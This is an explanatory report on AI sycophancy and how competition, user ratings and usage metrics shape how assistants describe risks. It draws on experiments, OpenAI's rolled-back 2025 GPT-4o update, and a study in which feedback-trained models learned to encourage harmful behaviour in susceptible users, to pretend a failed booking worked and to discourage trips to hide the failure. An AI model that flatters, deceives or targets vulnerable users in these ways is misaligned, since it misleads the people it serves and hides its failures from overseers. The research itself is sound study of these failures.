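Multiplying the departures by k changes their variance from 0.5 to 0.5k². For two bell curves with the same center, the mismatch is ½(R − 1 − ln R), where R is the ratio of their variances, here 0.5k²/0.9. Exposure is 1.20a, which the company can't change. The average squared distortion is 0.5(k − 1)², and dividing by 2v, or 0.2, gives 2.5a(k − 1)². So:

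loss = ½(R − 1 − ln R) + 1.20a + 2.5a(k − 1)²

At the best k, a small change makes no difference to the loss:

(5/9)k − 1/k + 5a(k − 1) = 0

With no checking, a = 0 and k² = 9/5, so k is about 1.34. The answers then follow the same pattern as the advertised assistant's, so the user has no way to detect the weaker assistant. For other rates of checking, multiplying the equation by k gives a quadratic. The user starts with some odds that the assistant is as good as advertised, and the table also shows what fraction of those odds remains after an average answer.

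| Share of answers checked | Best k | Odds left, honest policy | Odds left, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 93.1% | 100% |
| One in five | 1.19 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| All | 1.07 | 28.2% | 28.6% |

More checking reduces both the exaggeration and the reward for it, but never ends the exaggeration. When users check everything, the weaker assistant loses most of its credibility whatever it does, and exaggerating saves less than half a percentage point of it. A modest reason to be honest from outside the model, such as fear of a lawsuit, could easily outweigh that.

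Exaggeration is alarm only when the evidence points to more danger than the user expected, and false reassurance when it points to less. Percentages don't fit the model's bell curves, so for the calf, with its 10 in 100 chance of a clot, the table applies k to the difference in log odds. It gives the chance (out of 100) that each user would hear:

| Share of answers checked | Calm user, who expects 1 | Frightened user, who expects 60 |
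|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4 |
| One in five | 15 | 6 |
| All | 12 | 9 |

These figures depart from the model's assumption that the company and the user start from the same, correct expectation, because at least one of these two people must be badly wrong. But the direction of the errors follows from the definition of exaggeration.

Gentzkow and Shapiro reached the opposite result from the same motive because their sources could give only two answers. A mediocre assistant that must say "clot" or "strain" names the unlikely condition too often, so it looks better by agreeing with the user. If it can give honest estimates instead, they stay too close to what the user expected, and it looks better by giving bolder ones. The same assistant could therefore face opposite pressures depending on whether the user asks "Is it a clot?" or "How likely is a clot?"

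### Checking only the surprises

People check some answers more often than others. Someone who expects a muscle strain and is told she has one will probably just rest, while someone who is told she has a blood clot may well ask a doctor or another assistant.

Users' checking makes unsurprising answers safer for a weaker assistant. Its company wants answers that look like the advertised assistant's but that users are unlikely to check. In effect, it discounts each answer by exp(−D × the chance of a check). With D at 1.20, an answer that users always check counts for 30% as much as one they never check. This discount moves answers back toward what the user expects. If that effect outweighs the advantage of looking bold, the best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers.

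Even users who check 70% of the answers they expected could push the company into telling them what they already think. Suppose users check all surprising answers and a share a of unsurprising ones, and that the checking rate rises very steeply between the two. Sycophancy is then guaranteed if D × (1 − a) is greater than 0.29, which is half the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.5. This condition holds for any a below about 75%.

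Under a single policy, an assistant can be sycophantic about small surprises and exaggerate large ones. Cheng and Reshidi give an example in which the advertised precision is 0.97 and the true precision is 0.3. If users check a quarter of all answers at random, the assistant exaggerates everything by about 19%. If users instead never check answers they expected, and their rate of checking rises quickly toward a quarter as answers become more surprising, the assistant shades about 85% of its estimates toward the user's expectation and exaggerates the rest. A calm user would then hear mildly bad news softened and very bad news exaggerated.

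Better advertising makes the sycophancy worse, because a check does more damage when the assistant is supposed to be reliable, which gives it more reason to avoid one. Sycophancy also depends on the assistant's real ability. It fades when the assistant is nearly as good as advertised, because a check would expose little. It also fades when the assistant is very weak, because its honest answers would hardly differ from what users expected, so it has to exaggerate. Sycophancy should therefore vary from topic to topic. Removing rewards for agreement from training wouldn't eliminate it, because this company never used any.

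In this model, a surprising answer is more likely to have come from a good assistant, which by itself is a reason to check it less. Checking it more makes sense only if the harm from being wrong rises fast enough with how surprising the answer is, which seems likely for many dangers. A calm user who hears "strain" carries on as before, while one who hears "see a doctor today" stands to lose an afternoon. A frightened user who was about to leave for the hospital has more reason to question "strain". If both check this way, the company has a reason to reassure the calm user and alarm the frightened one, even though neither user prefers answers that agree with them.

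The model has no explicit rival and represents competition only through the user's ability to leave. Cheng and Reshidi take her checking habits as given, but in a real market, rivals would affect them. Checking a surprising answer with a second assistant takes a minute, so having more assistants to choose from might mainly increase the checking of surprises, the pattern that produces sycophancy. Users who caught an assistant exaggerating might also start checking it more, which Cheng and Reshidi leave out too. Real users also don't know a company's policy, whereas the user in the model does. Bold answers will more easily impress someone who doesn't realize that the assistant may be exaggerating to impress them.

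### Which dangers users can check

A check in the model reveals the truth exactly and at once. Few real dangers are that convenient:

| Question | What the user can check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Is my blood pressure high? | A reading from a home monitor | Minutes |
| Is this swelling a clot? | An ultrasound scan | Often the same day |
| Will this investment lose money? | Its price | Months or years |
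| Will this habit give me cancer? | Her own health, once | Decades |
| Could a war or pandemic kill me in the next ten years? | Whether it happens, once | Up to ten years |

Competition is most likely to reward accuracy on questions like the first two. If an assistant confidently says "strain" and a scan an hour later shows a clot, the user can't miss the mistake. But the scan shows only whether there was a clot, not whether "10 in 100" was the right estimate to give beforehand.

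Testing a stated probability takes many cases. Suppose the real chance is 10 in 100 and an assistant always says 20. A user who starts out thinking both figures equally likely would need to see the outcomes of about 80 similar cases, on average, before the evidence favored the right figure by 20 to 1. If the real chance is 1 in 1,000 and the assistant says 2 in 1,000, the user would need about 9,700 cases. No user has even 80 similar cases to check. Individual users can therefore punish an assistant for a wrong diagnosis, but hardly ever for doubling or halving a risk.

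Acting on a warning can also hide the fact that it was exaggerated. If a user takes blood thinners because an assistant exaggerated her chance of a clot, and she never gets one, the medicine appears to have worked. False reassurance about a rare danger also usually seems right afterwards, so users' experience tends to confirm whichever kind of answer the company gives.

When users can't check answers at all, neither reputation model rewards a weak assistant for a calibrated answer, but the two models predict different errors. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, exaggeration is greatest in this situation, with departures 34% too large in the worked case. For yes-or-no questions, Gentzkow and Shapiro predict that the assistant will lean toward what the user already believes.

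An independent tester could check accuracy better than individual users can by pooling cases. It could describe thousands of past patients to every assistant and publish how often the stated risks came true, which would expose an assistant that regularly doubled or halved the true risks. This would work for rare diseases, because somebody gets them every day. It would be much less useful for a new kind of pandemic or weapon, which has no past cases to test against.

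## Do users choose the more agreeable assistant?

In 2026, several research teams gave people versions of the same chatbot that differed in how much they agreed with the user, then measured which version people liked. People prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that criticizes them, but they don't seem to want more agreement than ordinary assistants already give. None of the experiments varied how large the chatbot made a danger sound, so they test whether competition rewards agreement much better than whether it rewards reassurance or alarm.

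### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done or plan to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, human replies that took a clear side endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 points higher. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Voters had blamed the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

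The paper summarizes this as AI affirming users "49% more often than humans", and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats it as "49 percent more likely". The figure is almost certainly in percentage points, because the three gaps of 48, 51 and 47 average 48.7, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from the Reddit voters' rate of zero. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* also uses points for the paper's chart of advice requests, giving gaps from 38 to 55 depending on the model. On those requests the models' rate was therefore about 87%, more than twice the human rate, so "49% more often" understates the difference.

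The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a model that took one of these two approaches.

Participants who got agreement were less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends, by 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, half of those who had received agreement apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received criticism. But participants rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the agreeing model 6 to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to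 it with similar questions. That 13% is 0.6 to 0.8 points on the seven-point scale.

These results show that people prefer agreement to criticism. They don't show whether people prefer agreement to an even-handed answer, because the experiments had no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Someone who describes a symptom, writes "it's probably nothing, right?" and gets a balanced list of causes may likewise take the list as a yes.

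### Trying three versions and picking one

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which 500 people described a personal situation and chatted briefly about it with three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o. One version agreed with them, one stayed impartial and one challenged their reasoning. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeing version, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

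People who chose the agreeing version were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often cited its objectivity. GPT-4o leans toward agreement even without instructions, so the researchers used a second pass to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies, which made it more reserved than a typical assistant.

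The other 45% are a substantial market. A company could try to win them with a more critical assistant, or serve both groups with one product if it could tell them apart.

The appeal of agreement lasted through a longer trial of 1,364 people by the same team. Over three weeks, participants had 12 conversations about personal matters with one of the three versions, while a control group had none. People with the agreeing version consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than people with the neutral one. They also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

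Dropout rates were similar for the three versions, but participants earned a bonus for finishing, so dropout is a poor measure of loyalty here. Compared with the neutral group, users of the agreeing version had a smaller preference for taking personal problems to people close to them, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and were slightly less satisfied with their social lives. An agreeable assistant may therefore attract questions that people would otherwise have asked a friend, without taking any users from a rival company.

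The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. This choice makes the differences between versions easier to detect, but probably also makes them larger than in everyday use.

### More agreement than usual

Ordinary assistants already agree with users a good deal, so a company deciding whether to make its assistant more agreeable needs to compare an ordinary assistant with a more agreeable one. Conlon and Schwardmann did this in their experiment on mostly economic decisions. Some conversations used the ordinary chatbot described earlier, and others used a version instructed to help people feel confident about the way they were leaning. The instructions raised the share of arguments that supported the user's leaning from 62% to 77%.

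People liked the more agreeable version slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later conversation. About 65% chose the same one overall. The 1.5-point drop could be chance, but the margin of error runs from a drop of about 3 points to almost no change, which makes an undetected preference for more flattery unlikely. Model quality had a larger effect, as people were 5.6 percentage points more likely to choose the same chatbot again if it ran on the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o.

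Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested both less and more agreement than usual. They had 200 people use one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. The accuracy-first version was told to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful. The default had no special instructions, and the other two were told to agree, either gently or strongly.

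People rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Ratings did not differ significantly between the default and the two agreeable versions, but the experiment had only about 50 people per version and could easily have missed a small difference.

The results fit together once they are arranged by what each team compared:

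| Experiment | Subject | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Conflicts with other people | Critical and agreeing | People preferred agreeing |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal situations | Challenging, neutral and agreeing | 54.6% chose agreeing |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | Accuracy-first and default | People preferred default |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | Default and extra agreeable | No clear difference |
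| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly economic decisions | Default and extra agreeable | People slightly preferred default |

Users' approval seems to rise as a chatbot goes from critical to ordinarily agreeable, then level off or dip as it becomes more agreeable still. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give close to the amount of validation users like best.

To measure how sycophantic other models are, the researchers sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the extra-agreeable one. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024.

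A flat trend could mean that companies have found the level of sycophancy users like, or that they are holding it down for fear of bad publicity. The test covered only each model's first reply, so it couldn't detect agreement that increases over a long conversation or as an assistant stores more information about its user.

### The cost of being less agreeable

If users do have a favorite level of agreement, competition may keep assistants from becoming more accurate, but it won't make them ever more sycophantic. Naveed and Fain tested their four versions on factual questions, with a simulated user who repeatedly argued for another answer. The accuracy-first version, which people liked least, ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable version.

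However, the people who rated these versions discussed matters of opinion with them, so they had no chance to reward a correct answer. In a second experiment, 198 people used the same versions for feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so those who used an agreeable one had little reason to regret it.

People may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its disagreement, and Naveed and Fain couldn't separate the two. Other experiments suggest that a company couldn't solve the problem just by delivering the same corrections more warmly. In one of the studies by Cheng and colleagues, whether replies were warm or machine-like made no significant difference to their rated quality or to people's intention to return. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, all three versions had the same instructions on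 tone, and people still favored the one that agreed.

Losing confidence may be unpleasant in itself. Participants became less sure of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the default. A calibrated answer about a sore calf would often have the same effect, whether the user first thought the calf was fine or feared that something was wrong.

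### How a sycophantic chatbot can still inform people

Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot favored each user's leaning but still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, the two groups' choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Chatting narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% expected the gap to widen.

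In the sore calf example, the calm user started with an estimate of 1 in 100 and the frightened user with 60 in 100. The sycophantic answers they received, 3 and 40, still reflected some of the evidence. If both users accept those answers, the gap between them shrinks from 59 points to 37, whereas a calibrated assistant would have closed it. A sycophantic assistant can therefore leave people better informed than no assistant would, but worse informed than an honest one would.

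This finding doesn't contradict the one about apologies, because the two studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who had used a chatbot with people who hadn't, while Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots with opposite instructions, and everyone in their experiments received advice. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, the convergence nearly disappeared, so sycophancy did distort decisions, but not enough to push people farther apart than they would have been without a chat.

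Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, like the patients who see through Kőszegi's doctor. In support of this, choices converged more among people who use AI at least weekly than among less frequent users. A conversation with the ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer.

This discounting could also hurt an honest company, because people used to flattery from other assistants may not believe its assistant's reassurance even when it is true.

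### Whose judgment is in question

Whether users prefer the more agreeable assistant probably also depends on the subject. Someone who asks whether they treated their sister badly may hear criticism as a judgment of their character, which hurts. Few people feel that way about estimating a tax bill, one of the 30 tasks in the economic experiment. When participants could choose which tasks to discuss with AI, they asked for help more often with complicated tasks and those with a correct answer, and less often with moral ones.

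The question about the calf is like the one about the tax bill, because there either is a clot or there isn't. But questions about danger often also involve the user's conduct. A person who has ignored a swollen leg for a week may want to know whether it is dangerous and whether they were foolish to wait. If an assistant tries to spare their feelings by saying that waiting was reasonable, it could easily make the swelling sound less urgent than it is. Similarly, someone who has already moved their savings out of the stock market might want to hear that a crash is coming.

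The studies also measured preference in different ways. People's answers about whether they would return to a chatbot had no consequences for them. The choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had a small consequence, because for 1% of participants one of the choices determined which chatbot they would use in a later conversation. Nobody in either case paid for a subscription or moved their questions to a rival. Participants in the policy discussions exchanged about as many messages with the accuracy-first version (3.6 per discussion) as with the strongly agreeable one (3.3), so message counts don't show a preference for agreement.

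### Users who notice, and users who don't

Some users catch their assistants agreeing too readily. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied posts and comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user proposed deliberately bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and reported that it supported them all. Others pretended to be someone else, or noticed that the assistant reversed its position when they reworded a question.

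Several users compared ChatGPT with other assistants and said that Claude or Gemini criticized work that ChatGPT had praised. The argument that competition rewards accuracy depends on this kind of checking, but users who check don't always switch. Other users stayed with ChatGPT and instructed it to be more critical. Their complaints wouldn't show up in its market share, and ChatGPT would remain agreeable by default for everyone else.

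Some people welcomed the agreement, especially those dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. About 9.5% of the discussions included serious concern about sycophancy, according to a rough estimate based on word lists. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the figure can't show how common such concerns are among ordinary users.

Many users probably don't notice when an assistant is sycophantic. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports three experiments in which people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Participants in the experiments on personal conflicts also often described the model that agreed with them as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

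These descriptions suggest that people take agreement as a sign of accuracy. But the people who tried three versions and chose the agreeing one mostly valued feeling understood, which seems more like enjoying agreement for its own sake. Users probably have both motives, in proportions that vary with the topic.

Noshin and colleagues cite research in which sycophancy lowered trust in a chatbot that was already very friendly, because people found it inauthentic. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the same research as showing that agreement without flattery raised trust. A company that wants to benefit commercially from agreement may therefore do best to have its assistant agree without complimenting users, which would also make the slant harder to spot.

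### Warnings about the assistant itself

An assistant can also give users unwelcome news about its own reliability. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested how 500 participants reacted to such warnings. One group saw only the usual brief disclaimer. Four others first read cards about the risks of AI models. Some of these groups read about risks specific to health, and some also read explanations of why the models go wrong. Everyone then viewed the same five sample conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

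The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific versions lowered it more than the general ones. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on an assistant. People who knew less about AI started out trusting it more, and their trust fell further. The warnings also shifted people's preferences between AI and web search for medical questions, but people still preferred AI for companionship.

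A company that explained its assistant's weaknesses this fully might lose users' trust, which gives it a reason to keep the disclaimer short. But the cards described AI models in general, so the experiment can't show whether people would leave a candid company for a less candid one. A drop in trust also isn't always bad for users, since many had trusted the technology too much.

A warning that the assistant may be wrong also differs from an alarming answer. "I may be wrong about your leg" and "your leg may kill you" are both unwelcome, but the first makes whatever the assistant says next less convincing, while the second may make the user pay closer attention to it.

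### Agreement is not reassurance

Users who prefer an agreeable assistant don't necessarily prefer one that tells them a danger is small, because agreeing with a frightened user can keep them afraid. Noshin and colleagues describe a person with anxiety who asked ChatGPT for figures on illnesses. ChatGPT supplied them without question and offered to find more, which the person said kept the anxiety going.

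An experiment could separate these tastes by offering calm and frightened people the same three answers about the sore calf. Each of the four positions predicts a different pattern of choices:

| What users want | Calm user chooses | Frightened user chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | "Almost always harmless" | "Almost always harmless" |
| Alarm | "Classic signs of a clot" | "Classic signs of a clot" |
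| Agreement | "Almost always harmless" | "Classic signs of a clot" |
| Accuracy | "About 10 in 100, see a doctor today" | "About 10 in 100, see a doctor today" |

If the experiment included only calm users, researchers couldn't tell whether people preferred answers that comforted them or answers that agreed with them. To make some users calm and others worried without changing the medical facts, researchers could have everyone imagine the same symptoms, then tell half of them about a stranger whose swelling was a strain and the other half about one whose swelling was a clot. The three answers would need to be equally long and warm.

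Participants would then choose which assistant to ask about a second symptom, once before learning what was wrong with the leg and once afterward. The second choice would show how much a visible mistake reduces an assistant's chance of being chosen. Earlier, training amplified a 55-to-45 preference into a strong habit. An experiment would need about 780 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference that small between two answers.

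Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of 127 papers which found that frightening public health messages generally persuade people, especially when they also explain what to do about the danger. This research measures persuasion rather than which source people choose, and someone can follow a frightening warning without wanting to hear from the same source again.

### The records that would show who leaves

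Even a good experiment of this kind would measure only what people preferred in a single session. To find out whether users leave, researchers would need records that follow the same people across several assistants for months. For each question about a danger, the records would have to include what the person asked, what they seemed to believe beforehand, how the assistant described the risk, what eventually happened and which assistant the person used for their next question of the same kind. Comscore's published market shares don't include this information.

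To tell whether users leave an assistant, researchers would need to track where they take their questions in the months after an answer. A single visit to a rival wouldn't count as leaving, because a user who hears "clot" may ask a second assistant and then return to the first. Frightened people may also consult more assistants whatever answer they get, so a simple comparison could wrongly blame alarming answers for driving them away. If an update made an assistant noticeably more reassuring overnight, researchers could reduce this problem by comparing people who asked about a symptom the week before with people who asked the week after.

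Even a large panel would contain few of the most informative cases. Suppose it has 500,000 members, 1 in 100 of them asks about a symptom like the sore calf in a given year, and 10% of those turn out to have a clot. That leaves 500 people. If the assistant had falsely reassured a fifth of them, researchers would have 100 cases showing how users respond to a dangerous mistake. If 20 of those users left, the margin of error on the 20% departure rate would be about eight percentage points.

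## How ratings and usage figures shape an assistant's manner

Companies can already see which of their own assistant's answers users rated highly and who came back the next day, and they use this information to choose between versions of the assistant. ChatGPT is the best-documented case because OpenAI has explained several of its choices and its employees have talked to reporters. The employees' accounts don't always match the company's.

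### The update that won its tests

In early 2023 OpenAI hired a firm to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, remembers colleagues asking why that would matter. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the article, some of them anonymously.

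That spring, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. They picked the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and tried them on some users in an A/B test. The winner was a version that staff called HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried it out in conversation. Before the release, the company had this evidence about HH:

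| Evidence | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test questions | Generally good | OpenAI |
| Preferences in the A/B test | Users liked HH | OpenAI and four employees |
| Daily return in the A/B test | Users were more likely to come back | Four employees |
| Conversations with expert staff | HH "felt" slightly off | OpenAI and a member of the tone team |
| Sycophancy tests for new releases | None existed | OpenAI |

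OpenAI let the users' verdict outweigh the testers' doubts and released HH on 24 and 25 April. Complaints began at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

OpenAI says its hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the *Times* that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if nobody put the concern in a formal report. If the employees are right, though, the company had a warning and trusted the usage figures more.

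Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI already had a rule against it in the Model Spec, the published document that describes how its models should behave. The rule had little effect in April because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that it ran before a release. Anthropic had built one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

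OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes had combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of these changes was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A modest change in weights can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer, while users' ratings add 0.2. If ratings make up half the total, the flattering answer loses 0.05 points overall and training discourages flattery. If they make up 70%, it gains 0.05 points, and training can turn even that small advantage into a habit, as the amplification formula showed.

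### Why the test and the public disagreed

The users in the A/B test liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. The two groups may have had different tastes, since people who complain online are not a random sample. But other reasons are possible, and they would apply to any company that tests its assistant this way.

A single flattering reply is pleasant and could be deserved. Flattery becomes obvious when people compare their replies and find that the assistant praises everyone just as highly. Users in a small trial have little chance to compare, while millions of users posting screenshots can do so within hours.

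A/B tests also can't measure damage to a company's reputation, because they measure only the difference between users of the old version and users of the new one. If newspapers mock ChatGPT for flattering people, both groups read the same articles. Some users in both may leave, and the difference between the groups stays the same.

The withdrawal therefore shows that public embarrassment can outweigh good usage figures. It isn't evidence that flattery drives users away, because HH was fully available for only about three days before OpenAI began removing it, and neither OpenAI nor the *Times* gives figures for how many people left.

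The public backlash was also limited to the most blatantly sycophantic version. OpenAI reverted to a March update called GG, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. GPT-4o then remained the default for about 100 more days. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which led to lawsuits.

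### How a model learns whom to please

Five months before HH, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model on users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

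They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Advice on trying something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | To pretend it had worked, or to discourage the trip |
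| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Training on approval produced false reassurance, as in the smoking advice, but also exaggerated worries. In the booking setting, the model sometimes questioned the user's plans with lines such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" If the user gave up on the trip, the model never had to tell them that the booking had failed.

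The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only a few users reward harmful encouragement. The model could read a short background on each user, which suggested either someone gullible or heavily dependent on the chatbot, or someone independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and give everyone else proper advice. The model still targeted these users when the backgrounds didn't call anyone gullible.

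Harmful encouragement can raise average approval even if only 2% of users are susceptible to it, provided the model targets them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it raises approval by 40 points among susceptible users and lowers it by 40 among the rest. A model that encouraged everyone would lose 38.4 points on average, while one that encouraged only the susceptible users would gain 0.8. The other 98% would not mark the targeted model down, because they would never see the bad answers. In an A/B test, it would look like a small improvement.

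Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behavior. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

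Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Scores on two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues often didn't change after training, even when every user was susceptible, and they didn't change when only 2% were. The added safety data improved the model's scores on such tests but did little to improve its behavior.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers call the smoking setup unrealistic. The models were small by current standards, although larger ones, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar habits. Still, the result requires only that a few real users reward bad advice and that the model can recognize them. Paid raters are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about who will judge it.

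### A less agreeable model and its critics

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with it, describes how OpenAI trained the model against flattery by scoring its answers for sycophancy in realistic conversations and using the score as a reward signal.

On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model. A model trained to lower its sycophancy score may do better on a similar test than in real use, so live conversations are better evidence. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI called these figures preliminary.

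Many users were furious when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o on the same day. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reported that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint on Reddit. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that some users had treated the old models as therapists, friends or romantic partners.

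OpenAI gave in quickly. On 8 August, in a post that Willison reproduced, Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it. A week later the company made GPT-5 friendlier, adding phrases such as "Good question" that it said were "not flattery". Turley described the original GPT-5 as "just very to the point", according to Dataconomy. TechRadar reports that some users still had GPT-4o until OpenAI retired it for good in February 2026.

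Users may have wanted the flattering model back for reasons other than its flattery. The software that chose which version of GPT-5 would answer each question broke down for part of a day that week, which Altman said made the model seem "way dumber". OpenAI had also taken away models without warning. And people can miss a familiar personality whatever it was like. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users grieved after an update changed their AI companion's personality. Some of the people who protested to OpenAI might also have done so if it had replaced a blunt model with a flattering one.

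The protest was also about warmth, which a company can change without changing how its assistant describes a danger. Adding "Good question" before "About 10 in 100 people with a calf like yours have a clot" makes the reply friendlier and no less accurate. But in the experiments described earlier, people still preferred agreement when tone was held constant, so a warmer tone may not satisfy everyone who misses GPT-4o.

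OpenAI also let users choose a personality. After the April withdrawal, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* argued that one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. GPT-5 later came with four optional personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, according to TechRound, and by November the options included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". Choice helps people who want criticism to get it, but it also lets people who want agreement choose that. This would do little harm if a personality changed only the tone, but it would matter more if the friendly version also made a blood clot sound less likely.

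### Code Orange

By autumn OpenAI was trying both to make ChatGPT safer and to increase daily use. On 3 October it updated the default model to recognize distress better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that this cut unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65 to 80%. The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

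This is unusually direct evidence that executives linked a chatbot's manner to competition, although it comes from employees' accounts rather than a published document. It doesn't show that OpenAI made ChatGPT more agreeable to reach the goal, since a company can also gain daily users with better search, a lower price or a popular image tool.

But even small changes in users' habits could have met the target. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. If the average user opened it on three days a week (an invented figure), about 343 million people would have used it on a typical day. To raise that number by 5%, OpenAI could have attracted 40 million more weekly users or got existing users to open ChatGPT on one extra day about every seven weeks.

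Harm to a small group could easily go unnoticed in an assistant's return rate. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 560,000 out of 800 million. In a trial with 100,000 users on each version, that would be about 70 people per version. If a new version doubled that number and all 70 extra people stopped using ChatGPT, the return rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. With a return rate of around 50%, random variation would typically produce a difference of about 0.2 points between the versions.

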